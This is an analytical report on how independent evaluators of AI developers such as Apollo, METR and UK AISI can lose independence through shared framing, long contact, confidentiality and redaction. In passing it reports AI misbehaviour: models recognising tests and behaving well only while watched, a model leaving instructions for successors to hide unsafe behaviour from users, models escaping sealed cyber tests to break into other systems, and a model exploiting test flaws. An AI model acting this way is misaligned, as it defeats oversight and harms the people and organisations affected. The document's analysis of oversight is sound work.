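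An evaluator can write the claims instead of the developer. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence to continue safely. Apollo published them on 1 October, more than six weeks before OpenAI announced a pilot built around the same claims. In this case, the framing passed from the evaluator to the developer.

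Small changes in wording made two of the claims easier to meet in OpenAI's announcement. Apollo wrote that strong tests should suggest the model "does not have a propensity for subversion". In the announcement, as quoted by Zvi, the claim is that strong tests "do not elicit subversion". A model that recognises a test and behaves well for its duration would satisfy OpenAI's wording but not Apollo's. This is a realistic worry, because in Apollo's tests for deliberate underperformance, GPT-5.5 showed moderate or stronger signs of knowing it was being evaluated in 52% of samples. Apollo also wrote that subversive reasoning "would be detected", whereas OpenAI wrote "detectable", which could be true of reasoning in a log that nobody reads. The announcement is only a summary, and Apollo may well apply its original wording, so this isn't evidence that OpenAI weakened the claims on purpose.

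Definitions matter as much. Apollo limits subversion to attempts to undermine the alignment or control mechanisms of a model or its successors. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began, during training, to leave instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. By Apollo's definition, this was subversion only if misleading a user counts as undermining control. Either way, it happened in training, so it would not refute the claim about internal use.

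The main objection is that nobody examines a risk unless someone has made a claim about it. The design could even reward developers for claiming less, because the evaluator then has less to refute. Apollo's list of four claims partly prevents this, because readers can see when a developer has left one out. But the list covers only scheming, so it leaves out biological weapons, for instance. Apollo itself calls its principles a minimal starting point, not a complete framework.

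UA.News reports that Apollo Research's access at OpenAI is limited to agreed claims, specific models and set periods. Under such terms, an evaluator that found a danger outside the agreed claims might not be able to investigate it. Apollo has also proposed broader assessments, in which outsiders would examine a model's later training in depth, including how the developer responded to warning signs. It suggests third parties could either do these assessments themselves or verify the developer's claims. Doing the assessments themselves would give them a better chance of finding something the developer had not thought to mention.

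### The burden of proof

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence think that evaluators have taken over a much larger assumption from developers, which is that development may continue until someone proves it dangerous. Their argument has four premises:

1. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree widely about how likely this is.
2. When experts reasonably disagree about whether an activity could kill everyone, those who want to pursue it should first have to prove that it won't.
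3. Evaluators follow the opposite rule, under which developers may carry on unless somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous.
4. Evaluations cannot prove that a model is safe.

They conclude that evaluation moves the burden of proof from the companies to the public.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and the fourth has good support. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. A model that fails a dangerous task might have succeeded with better tools or more time. When UK AISI let models use 100 million tokens (units of text) in simulated cyberattacks instead of 10 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the limit. The institute also considers the science too young for evaluations to certify that a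 system is safe.

The second premise is a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, and many people who work on evaluations sympathise with it. But if nobody can prove a model safe, a rule that requires proof amounts to a ban, which the campaigners accept. Anyone who doesn't want a ban has to say what evidence short of proof would be enough, which again makes evaluations necessary.

Most of the replies concern the third premise. Where no law requires developers to prove safety, the burden of proof is already on the public, so evaluators did not put it there. One defender compares AI with medicines. American companies once sold drugs without having to prove anything to a regulator, and the law shifted the burden to them in stages, with a major step in 1962 after a public outcry. On this view, evaluators are building the methods that a stricter law would need, and such a law is easier to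 pass if organisations that can run the tests already exist. The campaigners reply that evaluation diverts money and attention from the effort to pass such laws. Neither side has evidence of what would have happened without the evaluators.

Evaluators did not create the burden, as their defenders rightly say, but an evaluator can still accept or resist it in how it writes its reports. The difference shows when the evidence is inconclusive because a developer has provided too little information. The evaluator can then make its best guess or give a bad mark. Buck points out that a developer doing surprisingly badly gains by hiding it if evaluators make best guesses, but has a reason to disclose if they give bad marks for silence. Bad marks can also make a rating less credible, as some people at Google DeepMind felt when AI Lab Watch at first rated Google poorly on security because the company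 had disclosed little.

Apollo's four claims put the burden of proof on the developer, which contradicts the third premise in at least one case. But OpenAI has no stated duty to stop if Apollo cannot confirm a claim, and the burden has no practical effect until some rule attaches a consequence to that outcome.

### Shared words and tools

An evaluator can also pick up the developer's framing along with its vocabulary. Tom's Guide reported Anthropic's disclosure that Claude models had got online during supposedly sealed cybersecurity tests and broken into other organisations' systems. The word "misconfiguration" accurately describes a test environment that someone left open, but it places the cause in the setup and suggests that the remedy is to set up the next test properly. It doesn't explain why the models went on to break into the other systems. METR's proposed method for investigating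 incidents includes studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, but an evaluator who had settled on "misconfiguration" might never study them.

"Low risk" is harder to pin down, because it may mean that harm is unlikely, that it would be small, that it is smaller than with the last model, or that the model is below the developer's threshold. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an accident that kills 100,000 people is low in the first sense, but it amounts to an average of 100 deaths a year. Buck expects current risks to remain inconsequential until shortly before they become severe, so he separates the question of whether today's risks are under control from whether the developer is on course to handle later ones. An evaluator that answers only the first question could correctly agree with the developer every year that risk is low, and still give no warning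 before it becomes severe. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company as explaining that a similar phrase, "safer than its predecessor", means a better score on tests that somebody built.

Developers also supply tools. OpenAI gives evaluators guidance on how to draw out a model's full ability and asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex. This is reasonable because a poor harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory, can make the model look weaker than it is. GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks when the harness condensed earlier material to keep the important parts available, and in such cases the developer's help makes the finding more alarming.

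The risk is greater where the tool involves a judgment about the threat. OpenAI warns that a test of safeguards can overstate a problem if the simulated attacker has too large a budget. That is true, but someone has to decide what budget is realistic, and an evaluator that takes the figure from the developer lets the developer define part of the threat. OpenAI also suggests Codex as a possible common harness for comparing models from different companies. Evaluators would need to check that it doesn't favour OpenAI's own models.

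Cost makes such offers attractive. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, mention a cybersecurity benchmark on which several agents cost tens of thousands of dollars to evaluate, not counting the engineers' work. There are also too many records for people to read, so evaluators use AI models to search and grade them. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack did this and acknowledged that the method had limitations and biases.

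When an evaluator uses the developer's grading model, agreement between them can look like independent confirmation. In a hypothetical set of 100 transcripts that all contain bad behaviour, suppose the developer's grader misses 30. An evaluator using the same grader will find the same 70 and reach the same count. If the evaluator instead uses a different grader that also misses 30%, and its errors are independent of the first grader's, both will miss only about nine cases. In practice their errors would probably overlap more than this, which is a reason to have human experts check a sample, as Ryan says Anthropic recommends.

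Evaluators also supply tools to developers and to each other. UK AISI has written a template of questions to help developers evaluate their safeguards against misuse. In November 2024 Apollo Research announced that it was adopting Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, and METR has since moved to it too. A flaw in shared software could affect every evaluator that uses it, but at least the developer being evaluated didn't choose it.

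### Signs that an evaluator has kept its own questions

One sign of an evaluator's independence is that it raises a threat the developer did not. This is most convincing if the evaluator described the threat publicly before negotiating access, because readers can then compare what it wanted to examine with what it was able to examine. METR's proposal to OpenAI allows this comparison, and OpenAI stated in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. Without the proposal, readers might have thought that a study of one training run reflected METR's own view of what mattered.

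Another sign of independence is a willingness to reject a threshold or a scoring method. A reviewer can write that a model is below the developer's threshold and that the threshold is too high. Evaluators can be just as strict with their own measures. METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tests, and when METR excluded those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The correction made the model look less capable, so independence doesn't always lead to a more alarming result.

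A good report also states what the evaluator could not examine. Apollo's reports on OpenAI are to list the questions it could not assess. Such a list is useful only if it is specific enough for readers to know which claims to doubt, as in "we did not see the records of internal use for March" rather than "our access was limited."

Readers can also track these signs across reports by noting where each question came from. If an evaluator came up with four of the ten questions in its first report but none of those in its third, it may have drifted towards the developer's framing. Or the developer may have adopted the evaluator's questions, as OpenAI did with Apollo's four claims. The date each question first appeared in print would show which of them had adopted the other's questions.

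## How long and close contact changes an evaluator's judgment

Evaluators who spend months beside a developer's staff learn things that outsiders can't. They also get to know the people whose work they judge, and may come to see that work as those people do. Either the new knowledge or the change in view can bring their reports closer to the developer's account. Researchers have looked for both changes in auditors, reporters and inspectors, but have seldom followed the same people over time.

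### Moral seduction

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) tries to explain why auditors at firms such as Arthur Andersen approved misleading accounts. Moore and colleagues think the pressures on an auditor build up gradually and most auditors never notice, a process they call moral seduction. They consider deliberate collusion the exception, although economists usually model an auditor as choosing between an honest audit and collusion with the client.

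Part of this change comes from motivated reasoning. People who want to reach a certain conclusion look for evidence that supports it and scrutinise contrary evidence more closely, without realising it. An evaluator who hopes to keep working with a developer might accept a reassuring log at face value but ask for three checks of an alarming one.

People also favour members of their own group. Moore and colleagues cite experiments in which even a superficial tie to one side changed how people interpreted ambiguous information. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's six embedded evaluators as they would with a colleague. This should improve the evaluation, but it also gives the evaluators colleagues they might not want to disappoint. People who have to justify themselves to an audience with known opinions tend to move towards those opinions. An embedded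 evaluator talks to the developer's staff every day, while the public reads her report only once, months later.

Commitment to earlier opinions adds to this. Moore and colleagues imagine an auditor who approves a practice that is barely within the rules. A year later, objecting to something slightly worse would cast doubt on the first approval, so the auditor approves that too. In the third year, the auditor approves accounts that clearly break the rules, hoping the client will correct them before the next audit. By the fourth year, the auditor and client are covering up the earlier violations together. This is their hypothesis about how Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts.

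The same thing could happen with a technical threshold. Suppose an evaluator accepts a monitor that misses 2% of attacks. If the evaluator compares each new figure only with the last one it accepted, and allows an increase of up to a quarter each time, it could accept 2.5%, 3.1%, 3.9% and 4.9% in its next four reports. No single step is large, but the monitor ends up missing almost two and a half times as many attacks as it did at first. Anyone who compared the latest report with the first would see the change at once.

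Commitment to earlier opinions can also work against the developer. An evaluator whose first report was harsh would have to admit a mistake to soften it. Commitment should therefore cause drift towards the developer mainly where the early opinions were lenient, so the first report on a new developer is especially important.

Moore and colleagues distrust professionals' assurances. They quote an accountants' representative who told American regulators in 2000, "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being". If the bias is unconscious, he may have been sincere, and investigators will rarely find an email that proves the bias. But this makes the theory hard to refute, because neither a sincere denial nor missing evidence counts against it. Nelson, a critic of the article, wanted more data before anyone reformed the auditing system. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied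 in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier than reform.

### Experiments on auditors and advisers

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at a Big Four accounting firm five invented cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. They told half of the auditors that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others, and years of experience made no difference.

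These auditors had reason to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen after its collapse, and they had signed a consent form with "Auditor independence and bias" in its title. The researchers also had some of them work out their own answer before judging the company's, which could have made them less deferential to it but had no detectable effect.

In a second experiment, 112 people acted out the sale of a fictional company in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. The advisers gave their own side a report. They also told the researchers privately what they thought the company was worth, and earned a $3 bonus if their estimate was within $3 million of a panel of professors' valuation, which was $14 million. The private estimates averaged $17.6 million among sellers' advisers and $9.8 million among buyers' advisers. These estimates did not differ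 significantly between advisers who received a fixed fee, a share of the result or the chance of future business.

The advisers knew that their role had affected them but underestimated how much. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their valuations by an average of $0.13 million, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'.

The third experiment varied how well the advisers knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat next to them, and some first spent a few minutes exchanging details such as home towns and hobbies. All earned a fixed fee. The private valuations still differed by side ($16.5 million against $11.3 million), but closeness had no significant effect. Advisers who never met their clients were somewhat less partisan, but the difference could be due to chance. This result doesn't support an effect of familiarity, but it doesn't rule one out, because a few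 minutes of conversation is much less contact than months in the same office.

The bias in these experiments appeared within a single session. If embedded evaluators are subject to it, their bias could be constant from the first week, with no drift to detect. But the advisers, unlike evaluators, had an explicitly partisan job. The auditors in the first experiment were closer to the position of a paid evaluator such as Accenture, and the effect on them was modest.

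Moore and colleagues conclude that the advisers believed their own slanted figures, because their private valuations were slanted even when clients would not see them and the advisers were paid for accuracy. An evaluator with this kind of bias would write the same mild conclusion in its private report as in its public one, so comparing the two would not reveal the bias.

### Auditors who stay for years

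Moore and colleagues cite three earlier works for the claim that audits get worse as the relationship between auditor and client lengthens. One is a 1961 book of auditing theory by Mautz and Sharaf. In another, Deis and Giroux used official quality reviews of Texas school district audits and found lower quality where the same firm had done the audit for longer.

Several later studies of American listed companies found evidence to the contrary. Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002) compared clients of the six largest audit firms, matched by industry and size. One measure of the accounts' quality was how far accruals, the entries that depend on managers' estimates, departed from expected levels. Accounts were worse when the audit firm had been in place for two or three years than when it had been there for four to eight, and they were no worse at nine years or more. Carcello and Nagy (2004)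 examined companies that regulators had cited for fraudulent accounts between 1990 and 2001. They found that fraud was more likely in the first three years of an audit firm's engagement, and found no sign that it was more likely in long engagements.

An audit firm can keep a client for decades while its staff change, so Carey and Simnett (2006) studied individual partners, using data on Australian companies. Partners who had been with a client for more than seven years were less likely to warn that the company might fail, although long tenure made no difference to unusual accruals. These findings give some support to the rule in the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 that the lead partner must change every five years. The rule lets the firm stay and keep its knowledge of the client while someone new makes the judgments. Moore and colleagues consider it too weak and want companies to change audit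 firms.

None of these researchers could assign auditors to clients at random, which makes it hard to separate growing knowledge from growing leniency. Suppose a new auditor spots 50% of the problems in a client's accounts and reports 90% of those, or 45% of all problems. Five years later she spots 80% but reports only 56% of those, which is still about 45% of the total. An outside observer sees no change, although she has become much more expert and much more lenient.

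Clients can also create the appearance of drift by dismissing strict auditors. Moore and colleagues note that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. In a hypothetical pool, half the auditors are strict and object to 40% of accounts, while the other half are lenient and object to 20%. If clients dismiss 30% of the strict auditors and 10% of the lenient ones each year, strict auditors make up only about 22% of those remaining after five years. The average objection rate falls from 30% to 24%, even though no auditor has changed her standards.

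Studies that favour long tenure may make the opposite error. A company with something to hide may have just replaced an auditor who objected, so its new auditor's first years would look bad for reasons that have little to do with inexperience. Fixed rotation dates would help researchers avoid this error, because an auditor's severity would no longer affect when she left.

### Reporters embedded with troops

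More than 600 journalists lived and travelled with military units during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Embedding Journalists in Military Combat Units* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues) analysed 291 articles that four American newspapers published about the first five days of that invasion, of the 2001 operations in Afghanistan and of the ground phase of the 1991 Gulf War. Higher scores in the table mean more of the quality named.

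| Quality | Scale | Embedded reporters | Non-embedded reporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable tone towards the military | 1–7 | 4.27 | 3.42 |
| Trustworthiness of the troops described | 1–5 | 4.66 | 3.92 |
| Focus on particular events and people rather than context | 1–5 | 4.56 | 2.82 |

Embedded reporters' coverage differed more in focus than in tone. They wrote in detail about their own units but gave little sense of the wider war. Contexts' *Controlling the Media in Iraq* similarly describes how embedding gave reporters an insider's view of soldiers' lives but largely prevented them from covering what Iraqis went through. The equivalent in AI would be an evaluator who describes the safety team she sits with accurately and at length but hardly mentions the teams she never meets.

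One weakness of the study is that Defense Department public affairs staff scored the articles, although any sympathy they had for the military should have affected both groups. Another is that the comparison pooled reporters from all three wars, as the article counts show, so part of the difference in tone may come from the wars themselves. The wars are unlikely to explain all of it, since average tone varied by only 0.4 points from one war to another.

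Coverage of Iraq as a whole was no more favourable than coverage of the earlier wars, scoring 3.70 for tone compared with 3.50 for Afghanistan and 3.90 for the Gulf War. Perhaps other reporters covered what the embedded ones left out. Editors may also have assigned stories about soldiers to embedded reporters and critical stories to others, in which case the gap in tone reflects assignments more than any change in the reporters' views.

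*A Comparison of Embedded and Nonembedded Print Coverage of the U.S. Invasion* (Haigh, Pfau and colleagues, 2006) extended the work to 452 articles from three weeks of the invasion and three weeks of the occupation in November 2004. Embedded reporters were more favourable to the military in both periods. The coders also judged their articles to be more authoritative. This makes any slant more of a problem, because readers may give an embedded evaluator's report extra weight on the grounds that its writers were there. The evidence on tone is mixed, however. In a study of television coverage, Aday, Livingston and Hebert found that embedded reporters had among the highest shares of neutral stories of any type of reporter.

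The newspaper studies compared groups of reporters and did not track whether individuals changed. The difference appeared within the first five days of the war, far too soon for anyone to have built up a series of earlier opinions to defend. But these reporters relied on soldiers for food, transport and sometimes their lives, and METR's staff do not depend on Anthropic's in anything like that way.

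### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises some of the largest American banks, asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia University, to investigate its own failings. His 2009 report, as described by Common Dreams (2014), found that managers had used consensus decisions and layers of vetting to water down findings, and that examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors. Several people told Beim that supervisors had been too deferential to banks, and so less forceful in finding problems and following them up.

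One supervisor called it regulatory capture and said he had seen it set in within three weeks of starting the job. New York Fed officials asked Beim to remove the phrase, according to the ICBA post *Regulatory Capture Old News for Community Banks* (2014). ICBA is a trade body for small banks and has its own reasons to complain about how regulators treat large ones.

Beim learned what staff believed about their institution, but he had no comparison group of examiners working outside the banks. Much of the softening he described also happened above the on-site examiners. An examiner may have seen a problem clearly and recorded it before her managers toned it down. His report is therefore better evidence of deference within a supervisory organisation than of daily contact changing an examiner's mind.

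The evidence from the New York Fed's supervision of JPMorgan Chase is similarly ambiguous. National Review, quoting the Wall Street Journal, reports that the Federal Reserve's inspector general found supervisors had failed to follow up signs of trouble in the bank's chief investment office. In 2009, experts from across the Federal Reserve system recommended a full examination of the office, but it never took place. Three years later the office lost about $6 billion. The regular team scrutinized the office less than people from outside the team had wanted, but a shortage of staff could explain that as well as deference could.

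There is also evidence that keeping supervisors at a distance does harm. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela studied what happened when a federal bank regulator closed some of its field offices. The banks that those offices had supervised paid out more cash, took on more debt and became more likely to fail than similar banks in the same area. Whatever leniency the local supervisors had shown, the banks seem to have behaved better with them nearby. (A regional office is still much further away than a desk inside the bank.)

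The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and Bak-Coleman thinks embedded evaluation borrows from this model. The commission has long limited these inspectors to seven years at one site to protect their objectivity. The limit is a precaution and isn't evidence of when an inspector's judgment begins to slip.

Inspectors can also fail for several reasons at once. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's steel lid, although the commission had resident inspectors there. Reviewers later blamed, among other things, the commission's belief that the plant was a good performer and the inspectors' failure to understand signs of the leak they had seen. The belief looks like commitment to an earlier opinion, but the inspectors misread the signs because they lacked knowledge, and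 shorter stays would probably have made that worse.

### How far the comparison with bank examiners holds

Clubic reports that Anthropic justifies comparing embedded evaluators to bank examiners by pointing out that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. The company admits that the comparison is imperfect.

The comparison is sound on knowledge, because a developer, like a bank, holds records that outsiders cannot interpret without help from the people who made them. It is weaker on power, because METR's team cannot order Anthropic to do anything, while bank examiners work for a government body that can demand documents, order a bank to change its practices and impose penalties. A bank also cannot send away an examiner it dislikes. Examiners' salaries are public money even when they come from fees on banks, because the banks must pay those fees whatever the examiners find.

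Unlike bank examiners, whose reports are confidential by law, METR may publish its conclusions. This is one advantage evaluators have, but publication is also METR's main source of influence, so METR loses more than an examiner would by softening a report. An examiner can word a criticism politely and still have the bank ordered to fix the problem.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company, though he would still rather have them than not. Large banks, he pointed out, get teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process.

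The history of bank supervision thus supports putting people inside a developer, but gives little reason to expect that they will stay independent. Beim found deference among supervisors who had legal powers and public salaries. Evaluators with neither have no obvious reason to resist it better, although a team of six would probably lack some of the causes Beim identified, such as layers of management. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* goes further, arguing that embedding evaluators on companies' terms invites capture by narrowing the purpose of evaluation to what developers need. The paper bases this claim on incentives and does not measure the effect.

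### What applies to six people for a few months

The most relevant finding for Apollo's team of six, which has four months at OpenAI, may be that financial accounts were least reliable in an audit firm's first two or three years with a client. A newcomer doesn't know which logs are incomplete or which engineer to ask, so the developer's staff have to explain the system to her. Her report may follow their explanation because she has never heard another one. Replacing the team every few months to keep it independent would make this worse. The comparison with financial auditing is imperfect, because an auditor in her third year has seen only three rounds of accounts, while six people working full-time might learn a good deal in four months.

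The experiments suggest that keeping an assignment short does not prevent an evaluator from taking sides, since people can do so within an hour. The numbers don't carry over to evaluators, because no evaluator has the job of getting a developer the best price. But evaluators seem likely to share the advisers' inability to judge their own bias, so an embedded evaluator's confidence that she has stayed neutral is weak evidence that she has.

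Evaluators come to accept exceptions gradually, over a series of decisions, so a team that writes a single report has few earlier decisions to defend. METR, by contrast, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the past year. Replacing the reviewers would not entirely solve the problem if their successors felt bound by what METR had already published. Colleagues can help by noticing that a standard has slipped, but METR's embedded team works behind an information barrier that protects Anthropic's secrets, so fewer people are able to notice. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the team's work.

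The findings on partners who stay for more than seven years do not yet apply to embedded teams, because no such team has existed for even a year. An average over hundreds of auditors or articles also cannot predict what six people will do, because one friendship or one stubborn sceptic could change their report.

The volume of material may affect evaluators' judgment sooner than friendship does. Krell expects a six-person team with an employee's access to spend most of its capacity just keeping up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports. Evaluators who can't read everything will have to ask somebody what is worth reading, and the developer's staff are best placed to answer.

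## How confidentiality and redaction shape the public report

When an engineer tells an embedded evaluator about a problem, the public may not hear about it. The evaluator's contract may make the information confidential, or the developer may remove it from the draft, and the evaluator then needs permission to tell readers that something is missing. Any of these steps can make the report milder than the evaluator's own opinion. Some problems may also be missing from the report because engineers never told the evaluator about them.

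### What employees can tell an evaluator

Reuters reports that Anthropic gives METR's embedded team roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. The exception for privileged information may matter most after a serious incident. Companies often have lawyers direct their internal investigations, which can make the findings privileged, so METR might never see the documents that best explain what went wrong.

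Under the terms of OpenAI's agreement with Apollo that Zvi quotes, Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was down for two weeks in March. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring records, it can publish the finding. If it cannot get those records, it has to ask OpenAI to attest to what the engineer said. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

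Such a rule makes sense because engineers misremember things and speculate about systems they don't run, and because a formal statement commits the company in a way that a casual remark does not. But OpenAI has more reason to attest to flattering statements than to damaging ones. Its refusal is also ambiguous, since the engineer may have been wrong. And OpenAI can infer from a request for attestation that somebody has talked. Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, so OpenAI could often guess who it was.

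Employees have recent reason to worry about this. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. Two of them say the reason was their contact with evaluators, while OpenAI says it was breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Zvi adds that all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI's complaint concerned information shared during an outside collaboration on safety. Mikita Balesni, one of the three, says that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", because Altman had already promised evaluators employee-like access. All three see the November agreements as a retreat from that promise and argue that the terms make it easy for OpenAI to keep things hidden.

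Nobody outside OpenAI has published what the three shared, and the two accounts may be compatible. If they gave evaluators something that OpenAI had not agreed to release, the company could consider it a breach of confidentiality even though they thought the evaluation needed that candour. Their former colleagues have to decide what to tell evaluators without knowing which disclosures OpenAI would punish. As a hypothetical example, if five employees knew about a serious problem and each independently had a 30% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator, the evaluator would hear about it 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). If fear reduced each employee's chance to 10%, that figure would drop to 41%. When it didn't hear about the problem, the evaluator would not know that it had missed anything, so its private report would be too mild as well.

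OpenAI could reduce that fear without reinstating anyone by telling its staff exactly what they may share. Private interviews, which METR proposed to developers in October, would also help. Reuters found that one measure under discussion would have a developer's employees observe embedded teams as they work. This is meant to stop evaluators from taking secrets to competitors, but it would increase the fear, because an engineer with doubts about a safety test would have to voice them in front of a colleague.

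### Who approves the text

A confidentiality clause can in effect let a developer veto what an evaluator publishes. Reuters saw a contract with wording that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies usually demand this of the firms they work with, but for an evaluator, the confidential information may be the finding itself rather than just a trade secret.

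In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. Lawyers can check a draft for secrets, but it is harder to see why an independent evaluation should need approval from communications staff, who usually look after a company's reputation.

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". Yet two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed, according to one person. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe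 all of its discussions, so it may describe some of them. It also said that its previous evaluators had controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what to publish. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

A week later Anthropic announced terms that give METR more freedom than it had in June at OpenAI. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents or practices, and can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories. METR can tell readers what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic відкрила шістьом дослідникам METR доступ рівня співробітників*. The table compares these terms with others, using Reuters'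 report for Anthropic's terms and Zvi's description for OpenAI's November terms.

| Arrangement | Approval to publish | Redaction and other limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR testing GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve the post | METR could disclose that OpenAI had this right |
| Anthropic's lowest tier, including SecureBio | Anthropic must approve | The evaluator investigates a narrow question |
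| Anthropic's middle tier | Not needed | The evaluator can publicly challenge redactions |
| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Not needed | Anthropic can redact only narrow categories, and METR can publicly question its choices |
| Apollo inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | Apollo publishes two reports | OpenAI can request removal of confidential facts, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions |
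| Transluce at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | The first assessment lasts six weeks |

Apollo's protection depends on how OpenAI uses the word "confidential". OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to delete a finding because it is embarrassing, but many embarrassing facts about a company's internal systems are also confidential. METR's right to say that a redaction looks unjustified would be useful in such a case. Apollo's published terms give it a little less, the right to explain how a redaction affects its report, although readers could draw their own conclusions from a pointed explanation.

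Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. New evaluators may misread logs or publish dangerous details about pathogens, but Anthropic could correct the misreadings by commenting and remove the details with the same narrow redactions it uses for METR. Approval gives Anthropic more power than either purpose requires, over the evaluators least able to tell a sound objection from a self-serving one. Anthropic has also said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review, so SecureBio might soften a sentence to improve its chances even if Anthropic never refuses approval.

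A developer can change a report through comments as well as redactions. OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face attack, and the two nonprofits also revised its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings. Some of this feedback may have made the report more accurate. But emphasis and tone are a large part of framing, and changing them, unlike redacting, leaves no visible gap in the text. METR and Redwood also disclosed that their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting were affected by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Evaluators rarely admit this, and it means that the wish for continued access influenced at least some of their choices, if not their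 main conclusions.

### How removal changes the balance of a report

Suppose an evaluator's private report contains 12 findings favourable to the developer and 8 unfavourable, or 60% favourable. The developer redacts 2 of the favourable findings and 4 of the unfavourable ones. The public report then has 10 favourable findings and 4 unfavourable, so the favourable share rises to 71% although the evaluator's opinion has not changed.

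The developer in this example removed half of the unfavourable findings and a sixth of the favourable ones, but it may have applied the same rule honestly to both. An evaluator can report in one sentence that a monitor works. To show that it fails, she usually has to describe how, and an attacker could use that description. Unfavourable findings therefore often contain more material that a developer can legitimately withhold.

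Evaluators can limit what is lost to redaction by writing their findings separately from the details of the attacks. "The monitor missed 30 of 100 attacks" gives an attacker very little help, so the developer can leave that sentence in and remove only the description of the attacks. When both are mixed together in one paragraph, the developer has a reason to cut the whole paragraph.

Counting findings also gives them equal weight, though they are rarely equally important. A developer could remove one finding out of 20 and change the favourable share by only a few percentage points, even if that finding should have stopped a release. If the developer instead kept all 20 findings but removed the evidence for them, the favourable share would stay at 60%, but readers could no longer judge whether the evaluator was right.

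### The redactions in METR's November assessment

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in assessing how much AI is speeding up the company's research, but left METR's highest-level conclusions intact. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but noted that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to withhold.

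METR says Anthropic wanted to hold back confidential details that might speed up its competitors. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish said that faster progress elsewhere would worsen the risks that worry METR. He called this a trade-off and said that he thought Anthropic had made the right call, and that the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

The argument is plausible, because competitors would want to copy a technique that had helped to double a company's rate of progress. But the faster AI is accelerating research, the more valuable the explanation is to competitors, and the more evidence Anthropic can justify removing. Readers would then see the least evidence when the findings are worst and they need it most. It is harder to tell where Anthropic's commercial interest lay, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might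 have liked to see proof of rapid progress.

The redactions keep readers from checking METR's arithmetic and from interpreting the hidden evidence themselves. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it into one picture. Members of the METR team also disagreed with each other, and METR presented its main estimate as the view of most of the staff on the project. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal for questions this important.

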